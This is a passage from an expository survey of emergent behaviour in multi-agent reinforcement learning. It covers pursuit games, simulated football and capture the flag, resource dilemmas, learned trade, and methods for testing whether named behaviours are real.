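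At test time, pursuers that ran straight at the evader began to fail once they were no faster than it was. The pincer and the pursuers that couldn't see their teammates failed at 80% of the evader's speed and below, while the full method still succeeded at 50%. On an open plane, three pursuers at half the evader's speed close off only half of the escape directions, so this result must also depend on the shape of the world.

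The pursuers that couldn't see one another still learned to coordinate by taking fixed roles, each approaching from the same side every time. Those that could see their teammates also had preferred sides but left them when necessary, which probably explains their advantage at low speeds.

Grupen and colleagues estimated how much one pursuer influenced another by calculating the *mutual information* between one pursuer's action and a teammate's next action. This is 0 if knowing the first action doesn't help to predict the second, and 1 bit if the first action reveals which of two equally likely actions the teammate will take. The trained pursuers averaged up to 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for pursuers using the other methods. The trained pursuers' average rose as they became slower.

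This measure can rise even when the pursuers are not coordinating. In the paper's own results, it also rose slightly at low speeds for the pursuers that ran straight at the evader and ignored one another, an effect the researchers call "phantom coordination". A shared cause could produce this effect. If the evader turns left and both pursuers follow, one pursuer's action helps predict the other's, although neither has influenced the other.

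The comparison with pursuers that couldn't see their teammates is better evidence, because those pursuers made fewer catches. It shows that the teammates' positions were useful, but not that they were messages. A driver who steers around a parked car also uses its position. Grupen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an implicit signal as a physical position that other agents detect, with no intention required. Under that definition, almost any team whose members react to one another is signalling. Grupen and colleagues also changed how they classified the pincer, describing it in 2020 as lacking this kind of communication and in 2021 as having it, because each pursuer adjusts to where its teammates are.

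### One evader, five teams

Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory studied the evader instead in *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (2022). They trained three pursuers and an evader with a slight advantage together, then froze the evader's policy and replaced the trained pursuers with simple programs. A "chaser" heads for the evader's current position. An "interceptor" heads for the nearest point where it can meet the evader, assuming the evader keeps its present speed and heading. Both ignore their teammates. Each team played 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and play continued after a collision.

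| Pursuing team | Collisions with the evader |
|---|---|
| Three chasers | 144 |
| Two chasers, one interceptor | 907 |
| One chaser, two interceptors | 1,109 |
| Three interceptors | 1,377 |
| The original trained pursuers | 99,700 |

Replacing a single chaser with an interceptor raised the number of collisions sixfold, as the geometry would suggest. The trained team made about 72 times as many collisions as the best programmed team, but coordination may explain only part of that difference. The trained pursuers had trained against the same evader and may have learned its habits. A team that traps the evader can also collide with it repeatedly, so the count does not measure separate captures.

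The evader ran in circles with an average radius of 0.50 to 0.55 against the programmed teams, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 against its original pursuers. The arena extends 1 unit from its centre in each direction. Sharma and colleagues made a heatmap of each episode by counting the steps the evader spent in each part of the arena. Standard classifiers trained on these heatmaps correctly identified which of the five teams the evader had faced 96–99% of the time. Heatmaps with 25 cells separated the teams more clearly than those with 10,000.

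The classifiers show that the evader's movements depend heavily on who is chasing it. This doesn't establish Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that its policy contains several strategies for different opponents, because a single rule for keeping away from nearby pursuers could also produce different paths around different teams. A heatmap also discards the order of events, so it can't show what the evader was reacting to at any moment. Still, the tight circling had not appeared against the original pursuers, which shows that a trained policy can behave in ways that never appear with its training partners.

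### Cooperation or best response

A sceptic can explain all of these hunts without invoking cooperation. If one pursuer always chases, waiting on the evader's escape route is the *best response*, the policy that earns the most reward against the other agents' policies. Tsutsui and colleagues' pursuers learned independently and treated one another as part of the environment. The pair with handwritten rules divided the work using only distances, and three pursuers sometimes blocked for one another even though none was rewarded for a partner's catch.

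The argument for calling this cooperation is that "best response" doesn't describe how the roles came to fit together. A blocker is useful only with a chaser, and each role increased reward in training because the other pursuer was learning the complementary one. Pairs with a shared reward did better than predicted for independent hunters, and to do so, one hunter in the pair gave up most of its own chances of a catch. Biologists also define collaborative hunting by complementary roles, not by what the hunters think, so the simulated hunters meet the same standard as the lions.

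Both answers are compatible with the evidence, because a best response to a partner can also be a contribution to a joint hunt. It is fair to call pursuers cooperative if they take complementary roles and catch more as a result. These experiments provide no evidence for the stronger claim that a pursuer represents what its partner is trying to do. One test would be to pair a trained blocker with an unfamiliar partner that also prefers to block, and see whether the trained blocker takes up the chase before the evader escapes. Even if it did, a rule based on distance might explain the switch.

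## Passing, defending and dividing roles in team games

Coordination is harder in football and capture the flag than in a chase, because teammates' jobs change during the game and the opponents are also a team. Between 2018 and 2021, DeepMind trained agents in both games and reported that the agents passed, defended and divided roles. Match results decided which agents succeeded, but the agents also needed smaller and more frequent rewards, and the humanoid footballers were given human movements to copy. How much of the teamwork is emergent depends on how much of it was already built into those rewards and movements.

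### Football with simple bodies

Each player in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) is a sphere with a head and two fixed arms. It can accelerate, turn or jump, and it kicks by spinning so that an arm hits the ball. Two teams of two play until the first goal or for at most 45 seconds. Players move through one another, so they can defend only by getting to the ball.

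The researchers trained 32 players at once with *population-based training*, a method from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017). Researchers usually choose settings such as the learning rate before training and keep them fixed. Population-based training changes the settings as it goes, by copying successful learners:

1. The program draws four players at random from the population and puts them into two teams. Each player learns from its own experience of the match.
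2. The result updates the players' Elo ratings, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. A player rated rᵢ has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)) against a player rated rⱼ.
3. From time to time, the program compares a player with another chosen at random. If the first player's expected win rate is below 47%, which means that its rating is about 21 points lower, it takes over the other's network and about half of its settings.
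4. The program slightly alters some of the settings at random, and training continues.

The settings included the weights on each player's rewards. Players earned a reward for scoring and a penalty for conceding. They also earned two *shaping rewards*, which are extra rewards meant to guide early learning, one for moving towards the ball and one for sending it towards the opponents' goal. The program copied players based only on match results, so a weight that encouraged ball-chasing at the expense of winning would tend to disappear. The weight on moving towards the ball did fall quickly.

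Neither shaping reward refers to teammates, so passing is emergent under the working definition. But a long kick upfield earns the second reward whether or not a teammate collects the ball, so that reward favoured some of the kicks that later counted as passes.

Liu and colleagues counted a pass whenever two teammates kicked the ball one after the other, and an interception whenever the second kick came from an opponent. Teammates crowded the ball early in training and later spread out. The number of passes stayed flat throughout, perhaps because teammates crowding the ball also kick it in turn. But passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over the same distance.

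A more direct test placed one player with the ball behind two opponents and its teammate to the left or right. Early in training, the player tried to dribble past the opponents wherever its teammate was. In 100 trials for each side, the team completed 0 passes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. Late in training, it completed 76 and 56 respectively. The 31 early passes show that the count includes accidental passes, but the large increase on both sides is good evidence that the later player used its teammate's position.

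*Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) also produced coordinated pairs by training players first alone, then one against one, and finally two against two. By the end of training, its team made more passes than its opponents, including more long passes.

### Humanoid footballers

The players in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) have human-shaped bodies with 56 joints to control. They learned in three stages:

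- **Movement.** The researchers recorded about 1 hour and 45 minutes of people acting out football scenes. They trained policies to imitate short clips, then combined these into one controller that turns an intended movement into commands for the joints. The controller stayed fixed from then on.
- **Drills.** Single players practised following a moving target, dribbling, shooting and kicking the ball to a distant spot, with a separate reward for each drill.
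- **Matches.** Populations of 16 players learned two-a-side football. They earned rewards for goals, for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the goal. The training also penalised policies for straying too far from the skills learned in the drills.

The players' humanlike running isn't emergent in the strict sense, because they learned it from recordings. Dribbling and shooting aren't either, because the drills rewarded those skills directly. Passing is partly emergent. One drill taught players to kick a ball to a distant spot, but no drill included a teammate, so players had to learn from matches when to pass and to whom.

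For roughly the first 24 hours of training, both teammates ran after the ball. They then began to divide the work, with one going for the ball while the other often headed upfield. Liu and colleagues measured how often exactly one teammate was within 2 metres of the ball, and this share rose above 85%. By the end of training, 6% of touches were passes of at least 5 metres, and about 40% of those travelled more than 10 metres. Receivers were also in better scoring positions, according to a measure that analysts use for human football.

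The division of labour may come partly from the reward for moving towards the ball. One chart in the paper labels this reward "closest-velocity-to-ball", which suggests that only the teammate nearest the ball earned it. If so, the other player had no immediate reason to chase the ball.

In a test like the one for the simpler players, the passer kicked the ball towards its teammate's side 60% of the time, modestly more than the roughly 50% expected if it ignored its teammate. But players had become much more sensitive to one another. After five hours of training, moving the ball to a random place changed a player's policy 40 times as much as moving its teammate did. By the end of training, the ratio was less than five.

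Liu and colleagues tested how much help the players needed by repeating the training with parts of the method changed. Without the drills, players in two of three runs rolled across the pitch instead of running, and in the third they fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. With the drills but rewards only for goals, players could score but moved slowly and couldn't get up after a fall.

In another version, the researchers added rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out across the pitch. These players did worse than the standard ones, and the ball's average speed towards the goal was about 30% lower. Teamwork therefore didn't need its own reward, but it depended on players already being able to run and kick, and the researchers had to supply much of that ability.

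Learned team play has been slower to reach real robots. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) reports that simulated teams had learned to pass and assign roles, but real-world tests had mostly been one against one under controlled conditions. The paper aimed to close this gap with four-legged robots.

### Capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), agents played capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home, provided its own team's flag is still there. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag it is carrying and is sent back to its base. The agents trained two against two on randomly generated maps. They saw only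 the pixels on their own screens and had no separate channel for messages.

Each player takes 4,500 actions in a five-minute game, and agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent an *internal reward*, a table with one number for each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag, being tagged or a teammate scoring. They adjusted the tables using population-based training with 30 agents. An agent that did too badly against another copied the other's table and network, and the program then occasionally raised or lowered a number in the table by 20%.

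Early in training, the agents' tables gave a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting opponents score both doubled.

Evolution could change only how much each event counted towards the reward. The researchers chose the events and decided at the start whether each was good or bad, and changes of 20% can never turn a reward into a penalty. A teammate's score also counted as good from the start, so the agents were rewarded for their team's success before any of them had learned to cooperate.

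Jaderberg and colleagues tested cooperation without opponents by having pairs of identical agents fetch as many flags as they could on unfamiliar maps. The agents had trained only on the full game.

| Training method | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with the game's standard points as rewards | 9 |
| Population-based training with the standard points | 14 |
| Population-based training with evolved rewards | 23 |
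| The same, with a network that works on two timescales | 37 |

Evolving the rewards raised the score from 14 to 23, and changing the network then raised it to 37. This shows that the evolved rewards were useful. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from cooperation, because an agent that navigates better also captures more flags on its own.

The researchers also looked for behaviours without naming them in advance. They cut recorded games into two-second clips and described each moment by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent could see its teammate or was in the opponents' base. A neural network compressed each clip into a short list of numbers, and a statistical method sorted the clips into 32 groups. People could then look at a group, name the behaviour it showed and count how often that behaviour occurred.

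In one group of clips, an agent followed its teammate, and in another, it defended its own base. In a third, an agent waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, which researchers call base camping. If a teammate is carrying the previous flag home, the waiting agent can take the next one as soon as the teammate scores. None of the 13 events was following, waiting or defending, so all three behaviours are emergent by the working definition, although the growing penalty for opponents' scores probably encouraged defence.

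Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, so it may have been a useful habit for agents that had not yet learned anything better. The agents' mix of behaviours was most like that of human players after about 200,000 games, less than halfway through training.

Automatic sorting makes it harder for researchers to pick out only the most impressive clips, but they still chose the 56 facts and named the groups. Two seconds of play is also too short to tell whether an agent was supporting its teammate or just going to the same place.

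### Playing against people

Forty people who had experience with similar games played in tournaments with and against the agents, without knowing which players were human. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. The agents reacted faster and hit their target in 80% of attempted tags, compared with 48% for people. With their accuracy reduced to a human level, the agents still won more often than people did, so aim explains only part of their advantage.

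Two professional games testers then practised against a fixed pair of agents. After six hours on one complex map, they had learned to win consistently by drawing maps, studying the agents' favourite routes and telling each other how to avoid them. But on maps that changed every game, they won only 25% of the time.

### A new teammate

Agents that train together can settle on conventions that other agents don't share. Suppose a pass to either wing works equally well, as long as the passer and the receiver choose the same one. If one pair learns to use the left wing and another the right, each pair succeeds every time, but a passer from the first pair always fails with a receiver from the second.

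The humanoid footballers were especially likely to develop such conventions because each trained with a copy of itself. The simpler footballers had more varied teammates, but these all came from one population whose members regularly copied one another. Neither study tested players with teammates from outside their own training population.

Some of the capture-the-flag agents played alongside people, which tested how they did with unfamiliar teammates. In the tournaments, people beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent on their own team, and then their chance of winning was 5%. Jaderberg and colleagues say this suggests that the agents could cooperate with teammates they didn't know. The result shows that an agent was still useful beside a stranger, but a strong agent might have won those games with little help from its partner.

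Later research tests this more directly through *zero-shot coordination*, in which an agent works with an unfamiliar partner without any practice together. *CooT* (2025) takes an easier approach, letting an agent adapt to its partner from a small amount of shared experience. A common test is Overcooked, a game in which players prepare and deliver meals in a shared kitchen.

*Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended Overcooked to games in which a team has to work with a group of unfamiliar agents. Agents trained with the paper's method were better than agents trained by ordinary self-play at coordinating with their teammates and the unfamiliar agents at the same time.

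Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, warn that this may produce a single policy that works reasonably well with every partner without adapting to any of them. Their agent instead estimates what its teammate is trying to do and selects one of several policies. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, encourage agents to pay attention to the same objects as their partners. Because the objects are there whoever the partner is, the agents depend less on conventions from training. Benintendi and colleagues report better coordination with unknown partners.

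These studies suggest that agents can work well with new teammates, but that success with a familiar partner is poor evidence that they will. Liu and colleagues could easily have tested this with their humanoid footballers, because they trained three separate populations. They could have paired a passer from one population with a receiver from another and counted how many passes reached the receiver.

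## Aggression, restraint and trade over scarce resources

Agents that share a limited supply of food have no preset teams, unlike those in football and capture the flag. Each may gain by cooperating with the others, driving them off or trading with them. In experiments published since 2017, agents learned all three behaviours, most of them without a direct reward. But the designers gave the agents tools, such as a beam that removes a rival or an action that offers a trade, and some of the behaviour resulted from these tools.

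### Dilemmas made of policies

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating takes a single move, which is to stay silent. An agent in a simulated orchard has no "cooperate" action. It can only walk, turn and pick fruit, and whether it is cooperating depends on what it does over hundreds of steps. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore treat whole policies as the choices. There are four payoffs:

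- R is what each agent gets if both cooperate.
- P is what each gets if both defect.
- T is what a defector gets against a cooperator.
- S is what that cooperator gets.

The game is a sequential social dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S (or both).

The third condition means that steady cooperation gives agents more reward than taking turns to exploit each other. T > R is called greed, because an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator. P > S is called fear, because an agent facing a defector does better by defecting too.

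Suppose two peaceful agents collect 30 apples each, and two aggressive agents collect 15 each. When an aggressive agent meets a peaceful one, the aggressive agent collects 40 and the peaceful one 5. Then R = 30, P = 15, T = 40 and S = 5. All the conditions hold, including both greed and fear, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If two aggressive agents collected only 3 apples each, only greed would remain, and the game would be Chicken. If they still collected 15 each but an aggressive agent got only 25 against a peaceful one, only fear would remain, and the game would be a Stag Hunt.

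Leibo and colleagues estimated a game's payoffs by training some agents in conditions that encourage cooperation and others in conditions that encourage defection, then matching the resulting policies against one another and averaging the returns. Cooperation is a matter of degree, so this method needs a measure of behaviour with two cut-offs, one for cooperation and one for defection. Policies that fall between them count as neither.

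### Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Gathering*, two agents collect apples on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a set delay. Each agent can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other agent for a set number of steps. A hit brings no direct reward or penalty, so firing benefits an agent only if it leaves that agent more apples.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a hit removed an agent from play. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training, and when the rate of firing changed with further training, it nearly always rose. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, the agents gained nothing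 from aggression and didn't learn it.

Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time, which is why P is greater than S.

The beam was one of eight actions, so an agent acting at random would fire it about once in eight steps. The designers supplied the beam and its effect, and the agents had to learn when firing was useful and how to hit a moving target. The link between scarcity and aggression is emergent under the working definition, because the reward function has no term for either. But the measure of aggression counts shots whether or not they hit, so a high rate doesn't show how well an agent aims at its rival.

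In *Wolfpack*, two agents called wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Leibo and colleagues found more wolves per capture when they raised the bonus for joint captures or widened the radius. The wolves cooperated either by finding each other first and then hunting together, or by one wolf finding the prey and waiting for the other.

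Here the designers built in more of the result, because the reward favours joint captures. Waiting for a partner is emergent, but the advantage of having one nearby comes from the reward they chose. A wider radius also includes a partner that happens to be passing, so part of the increase may not involve coordination.

### Larger networks, opposite effects

When Leibo and colleagues gave agents larger neural networks, the agents became more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so a theory based only on payoffs would treat them as the same game.

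Their explanation is that a larger network helps with whichever policy is harder to learn. In Gathering, aggression is harder because an agent has to track its rival and aim, while a peaceful agent can collect apples and almost ignore the rival. In Wolfpack, hunting jointly is harder because a wolf has to adjust its movements to its partner's, while a lone wolf can ignore its partner. So the extra capacity made agents better at responding to each other, which led to more shooting in Gathering and more joint hunting in Wolfpack.

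This explanation fits the results well, but Leibo and colleagues didn't test it separately. If it is correct, widening the beam to make aiming easier should make agents with small networks aggressive too.

Two other settings each had the same effect in both games. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to later rewards, defected more. In Gathering, removing a rival takes time now but yields more apples later. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience helped agents dodge the beam in Gathering and coordinate in Wolfpack.

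### A harvest that can run out

Apples in Gathering always grow back, so taking as many as possible hurts only the other agent. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues made regrowth depend on how many apples the agents leave. At each step, the chance that a picked apple grows back is 10% if more than four others remain within two squares, 5% if three or four remain, 1% if one or two remain, and zero if none remain. An empty spot with five apples around it refills in ten steps on average, but a patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends.

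An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples. Groups went through three phases:

1. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered, collected apples as they came across them and learned not to bother with their beams. Apples stayed plentiful.
2. The agents then became so efficient that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
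3. After about 1,500 episodes the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level. Over the same period, the agents fired at one another more and more.

A hit removed an agent for 25 steps, again without any direct reward or penalty. Agents first learned to fire when apples were very scarce, to stop a rival from taking the last ones, and later fired when apples were more plentiful too. This kept more agents out of play at any moment, so the rest picked fewer apples in total and the trees had time to recover. When Perolat and colleagues removed the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

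The group's harvest became sustainable, but this is poor evidence that any agent learned restraint. An agent hit by the beam can't harvest, so each hit protects the apples, whatever the reason for firing. In the human experiments that inspired the game, participants could pay a fee to fine one another, and a fined participant could keep harvesting. If the agents had fines instead of the beam, the apples would recover only if the agents learned to pick fewer.

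The resulting equilibrium was also wasteful. Late in training, an agent earned more by tagging whatever the others did, so the only stable outcome was for everyone to tag, even though the average return was highest when seven of the players did not tag.

Perolat and colleagues also looked for agents that would keep others out of an area. They gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, and it learned to stay in a small part of the map and drive the others away. It collected more apples than they did because it kept its area well stocked while they exhausted the rest of the map. This resembles private property, although the designers had armed only that agent.

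In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues let all twelve agents tag and varied the walls around four regions. When each region had a single entrance, harvests were unequal, because the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could keep most of the apples behind it. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but not if one was richer. Being the first to learn gave no such advantage when there were extra entrances or no walls. Since the agents had equal abilities, this is better evidence that exclusion can arise from learning, though the exclusion still depended on walls that made an area easy to guard.

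### Learning to enforce a pointless rule

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied punishment for breaking a rule. Their agents foraged for berries, including one poisonous kind. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had difficulty learning which berry had harmed them.

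The researchers then made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate one got a visible mark, and other agents earned a reward for punishing it. Agents learned to avoid the poison better than before, because punishment soon after eating is easier to connect with the berry than a delayed illness.

They then added a taboo against a harmless berry. By itself this rule only deprives agents of food, but it raised the group's overall returns further. More forbidden berries meant more offenders, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Agents learn to obey a rule only after others have learned to enforce it, so this practice also helped them learn to avoid the poisonous berry.

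The designers chose both taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded the agents that punished them. Punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off, and the reward removes that obstacle. The experiment therefore shows how agents can learn to enforce and obey a rule, but not how a group comes to have one. Designers can also let agents reward one another, which gives the agents a different way to influence, and even manipulate, each other.

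### A market in fruit

Trade is harder to discover than aggression because two agents must meet when each has something the other wants. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) introduced a game called Fruit Market in which agents learned to trade.

Half of the ten players are apple farmers. They harvest apple trees immediately but have only a 5% chance per step of harvesting a banana tree. They earn 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. The other half are banana farmers, for whom the harvest chances and rewards are reversed. Moving carries a small penalty, and a player that hasn't eaten for 30 steps loses 1 per step until it eats.

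Agents trade through 18 offer actions, which cover every exchange of up to three apples for up to three bananas. An offer stays open until the agent changes it or trades. When two agents within four squares of each other have compatible offers, the program swaps the fruit. If several partners are available, the program chooses the one with the most generous offer.

The agents soon specialised in the fruit they harvested well and traded it for the fruit they preferred. When both kinds of tree were equally common, they settled on three apples for three bananas. When apple trees were twice as common, the exchange rate fell to two bananas for three apples. The rewards did not determine these rates, because every available rate was better than not trading. Even an apple farmer that sells three apples for one banana earns 8 instead of 3.

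Prices also varied from place to place, but only when something kept the agents apart. Johanson and colleagues built a map with an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a mixed region between them:

- When agents could walk anywhere, one apple cost one banana everywhere.
- With thin walls that agents could trade across but not cross, three apples cost about two bananas on the apple-rich side, and two apples cost about three bananas on the other.
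- With thick walls that also blocked trade, three apples cost one banana in the apple-rich region and one apple cost three bananas in the banana-rich region.

On the map with thin walls, some agents in the middle region became merchants when the researchers cut the trees there to a quarter of the usual number or fewer. With a tenth of the usual trees, one apple farmer harvested about 13 apples per episode but sold 69, because it bought 63 from the apple-rich side. Nobody gave it a merchant's role or a reward for buying and selling. With half the usual number of trees or more, no apple farmer in the middle region bought any apples.

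Other responses fit economic theory less well. Apple production barely changed with the price, and when banana farmers earned up to five times as much reward for eating an apple, they didn't give more in exchange for apples. Johanson and colleagues call their results on supply and demand a partial success.

### What trade depended on

Johanson and colleagues also changed parts of the game and trained new agents each time:

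| Change | Effect on trade |
|---|---|
| No penalty for hunger | Almost none |
| No penalty for hunger, and farmers can harvest only their own kind of fruit | Appeared, but more slowly |
| Moving costs four times as much | Largely disappeared |
| Agents drop fruit or give it away instead of making offers | None; agents soon stopped using these actions |
| Two offers must match exactly | Little or none in 4 of 14 settings, with unpredictable prices |
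| Agents adjust an offer one fruit at a time | Appeared in only 4 of 14 settings |
| An older learning algorithm | None; many agents didn't even learn to eat regularly |

The most surprising effect is that the hunger penalty helped agents learn to trade, even though trained agents almost never incurred it. Without the penalty, an apple farmer spent much of its time slowly harvesting the bananas it preferred and immediately ate whatever it picked, so it had no spare fruit to offer and couldn't learn what an offer does. The penalty gave agents a reason early in training to harvest the easy fruit and carry some of it.

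Johanson and colleagues also added an action that accepted the best nearby offer, which made trade more frequent but less fair. In all 14 settings, one kind of farmer came to make all the offers while the other only accepted them, and the price shifted in favour of those making the offers. The other kind probably settled on accepting because it was easier to learn.

The designers therefore built most of the exchange into the environment. They divided the agents into roles that needed each other, made the swap automatic and ruled out theft. The rules also influenced prices. An apple farmer that offered more than its neighbours was served first, so it had an immediate reason to compete. When offers had to match exactly, this advantage disappeared and prices no longer followed supply reliably. The agents did discover that trading was beneficial, which prices to offer and, in a few cases, how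 to be a merchant.

### Exchange around a campfire

Agents in another game learned to exchange food using the drop action that Fruit Market agents abandoned. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) trained four agents that could pick up food and put it down, but the game had no offers or automatic swaps. Fruit grows on one side of the map and greens on the other. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it has both to eat and only 0.1 while it has one. Day and night last 24 steps each. An agent in the dark can lose up to 10 per step, and only a small area around a campfire is fully safe.

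For about 55,000 rounds of training, the agents foraged by day and waited by the fire at night without trading. Then they began to make small exchanges. In four of five runs, the agents eventually formed two pairs that together exchanged about nine units of each food over three nights. The partners stood on neighbouring squares, put down half a unit each, then swapped places and picked up what the other had left.

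Meeting on one square would have been simpler, so Garbus and Pollack suspected that the distance protected agents from cheats. They took control of individual agents and tried to take a partner's food without giving anything in return. The partner took its food back every time. They had more success as third parties, stealing from seven of the eight pairs. When they separated an agent from its usual partner, it often traded little or nothing with a new one, so many agents had learned to trade with a particular partner rather than with anyone who had food.

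In the fifth run, two agents shared a patch of fruit and a third had a patch of greens to itself. Before trading with one of the fruit gatherers, the greens gatherer left some food for the other, which went to collect it and stayed away from the pair. When Garbus and Pollack prevented the greens gatherer from leaving food, the excluded fruit gatherer got in the way of the trade, at one point moving onto the square where the other fruit gatherer had put down fruit for the greens gatherer.

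Garbus and Pollack compare this to *tolerated theft*, an idea from anthropology in which individuals with plenty of food let others take some because defending it isn't worth the trouble. Their intervention is good evidence that the food kept the third agent away. "Theft" fits less clearly, since the owner put the food down before anyone tried to take it, and giving someone food to stay away might be a closer description. Garbus and Pollack also say that the game has no mechanism for stealing, but any agent can pick up food that another has dropped, so the opportunity to interfere was built in.

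They argue that the campfire made exchange possible by keeping the same agents together with nothing else to do. With a weaker night penalty, agents traded less, and with no penalty some gave away surplus food but got almost nothing back. But weakening the penalty also lets an agent stay out at night and collect both foods for itself, so the comparison can't separate the effect of time together from the effect of needing a partner.

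Prices behaved differently from those in Fruit Market. When one food was 1.5 times as plentiful as the other, agents still exchanged them at close to one for one, and those with the more plentiful food ate what was left over. Garbus and Pollack don't explain this. An agent at the campfire may have had little to gain from making a better offer, because it dealt with one regular partner and no rule gave priority to generous traders.

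## How researchers check that a behaviour is what its name says

Most names for emergent behaviour come from someone watching recorded games and using the human word for something that looks familiar. That word usually implies more than the recording shows. A video can show an agent standing behind a wall, but "hiding" implies that the agent stands there because of what a seeker can see. Garbus and Pollack called one agent's habit of leaving food for another "tolerated theft", but the same recordings would also fit giving a rival food so that it stays away. Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, describe a similar problem with teamwork, where it is hard to tell whether agents have learned to coordinate or have found some other way to exploit the reward.

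### Five common tests

The simplest test is to count something the name implies and compare the count with what chance would produce. *Emergent interactions lead to collective frustration in robotic matter* (Bektas, Alsina and Rulands, 2025) did this with 200 simulated particles on a ring, each with its own small neural network. A particle received a large penalty for moving onto an occupied site and a small reward for any other move. On crowded rings, the particles formed two groups travelling in opposite directions. If each particle had picked its direction by tossing a coin, the number going clockwise would typically have differed from 100 by about 7. The actual splits varied significantly less than that from run to run, so the particles must have influenced one another.

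A count can also match a behaviour's name by accident. Grupen examined an episode of "phantom coordination" in which pursuers that ignored one another surrounded an evader in a triangle for 60 steps. Because the game world wraps around, one pursuer was equally far from the evader in both directions and kept switching between left and right, while the other two approached from above and below. Heatmaps like those of the evader in Sharma and colleagues' study can also mislead, because they show only where an agent went.

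In an ablation, researchers remove one ingredient, train new agents and check whether the behaviour still appears. Trade in Fruit Market, for example, almost disappeared without the penalty for hunger. An ablation shows what the behaviour needs to develop, but the new agents may reach a similar result in a different way. Grupen's pursuers still divided the work when they could not see their teammates, because each learned to approach from a fixed side. The pursuers that could see their teammates may still have relied on doing so.

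Researchers can also keep a trained policy fixed and replace or remove the other agent. If a hider builds the same shelter when there is no seeker, the building doesn't depend on a seeker's presence. But an empty arena may be unlike anything in the hider's training, so a change in its behaviour could be a reaction to the unfamiliarity. Trying several replacements, such as a seeker that stands still and one that wanders at random, makes such a reaction easier to detect.

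A transfer test gives the agents a new task in which the named skill should help, and compares them with agents that learn the task from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did poorly when the new task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Agents can fail such a test even if they have the skill, because the network may have it in a form that further training cannot reuse. They may also succeed because of something more general than the skill, such as a better memory for places.

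Finally, researchers can repeat the training with different random starting values, called seeds, and count the runs in which the behaviour appears. *Beyond Rewards*, by Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, compares two of 50 such runs that ended with similar returns. One of the three agents behaved the same way in both runs, but the other two did not, a difference the researchers would have missed if they had looked only at the returns. Chen and colleagues also found that patterns of influence among their box-pushing agents differed between runs. Repeating the training shows how reliably a behaviour appears, but it doesn't test whether researchers have named the behaviour correctly.

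### Overwriting what an agent "knows"

In an ordinary policy network, the numbers between the observation and the action have no agreed meaning, so nobody can delete "where my teammate is" and leave everything else in place. Grupen and colleagues made this possible with *concept bottleneck policies*, which work as follows:

1. The researchers list concepts that people can read. For a cooking game, these include each agent's position, the direction it faces, whether it is carrying a tomato, a dish or soup, and how far the pot has cooked.
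2. The first part of the network predicts the value of every concept from the agent's observation. During training, the simulator supplies the correct values.
3. The second part chooses an action using only those predictions.
4. After training, the researchers overwrite a prediction with another value, such as 0, and measure how much reward the team loses.

Training minimises L_RL + λL_C, where L_RL is the usual reward-based loss, L_C measures the errors in the predicted concepts, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ at 0.5 or less, the agents earned as much reward as ordinary agents. With λ at 5 or more, they earned no reward except in the simplest kitchen, because learning the concepts kept them from learning the task.

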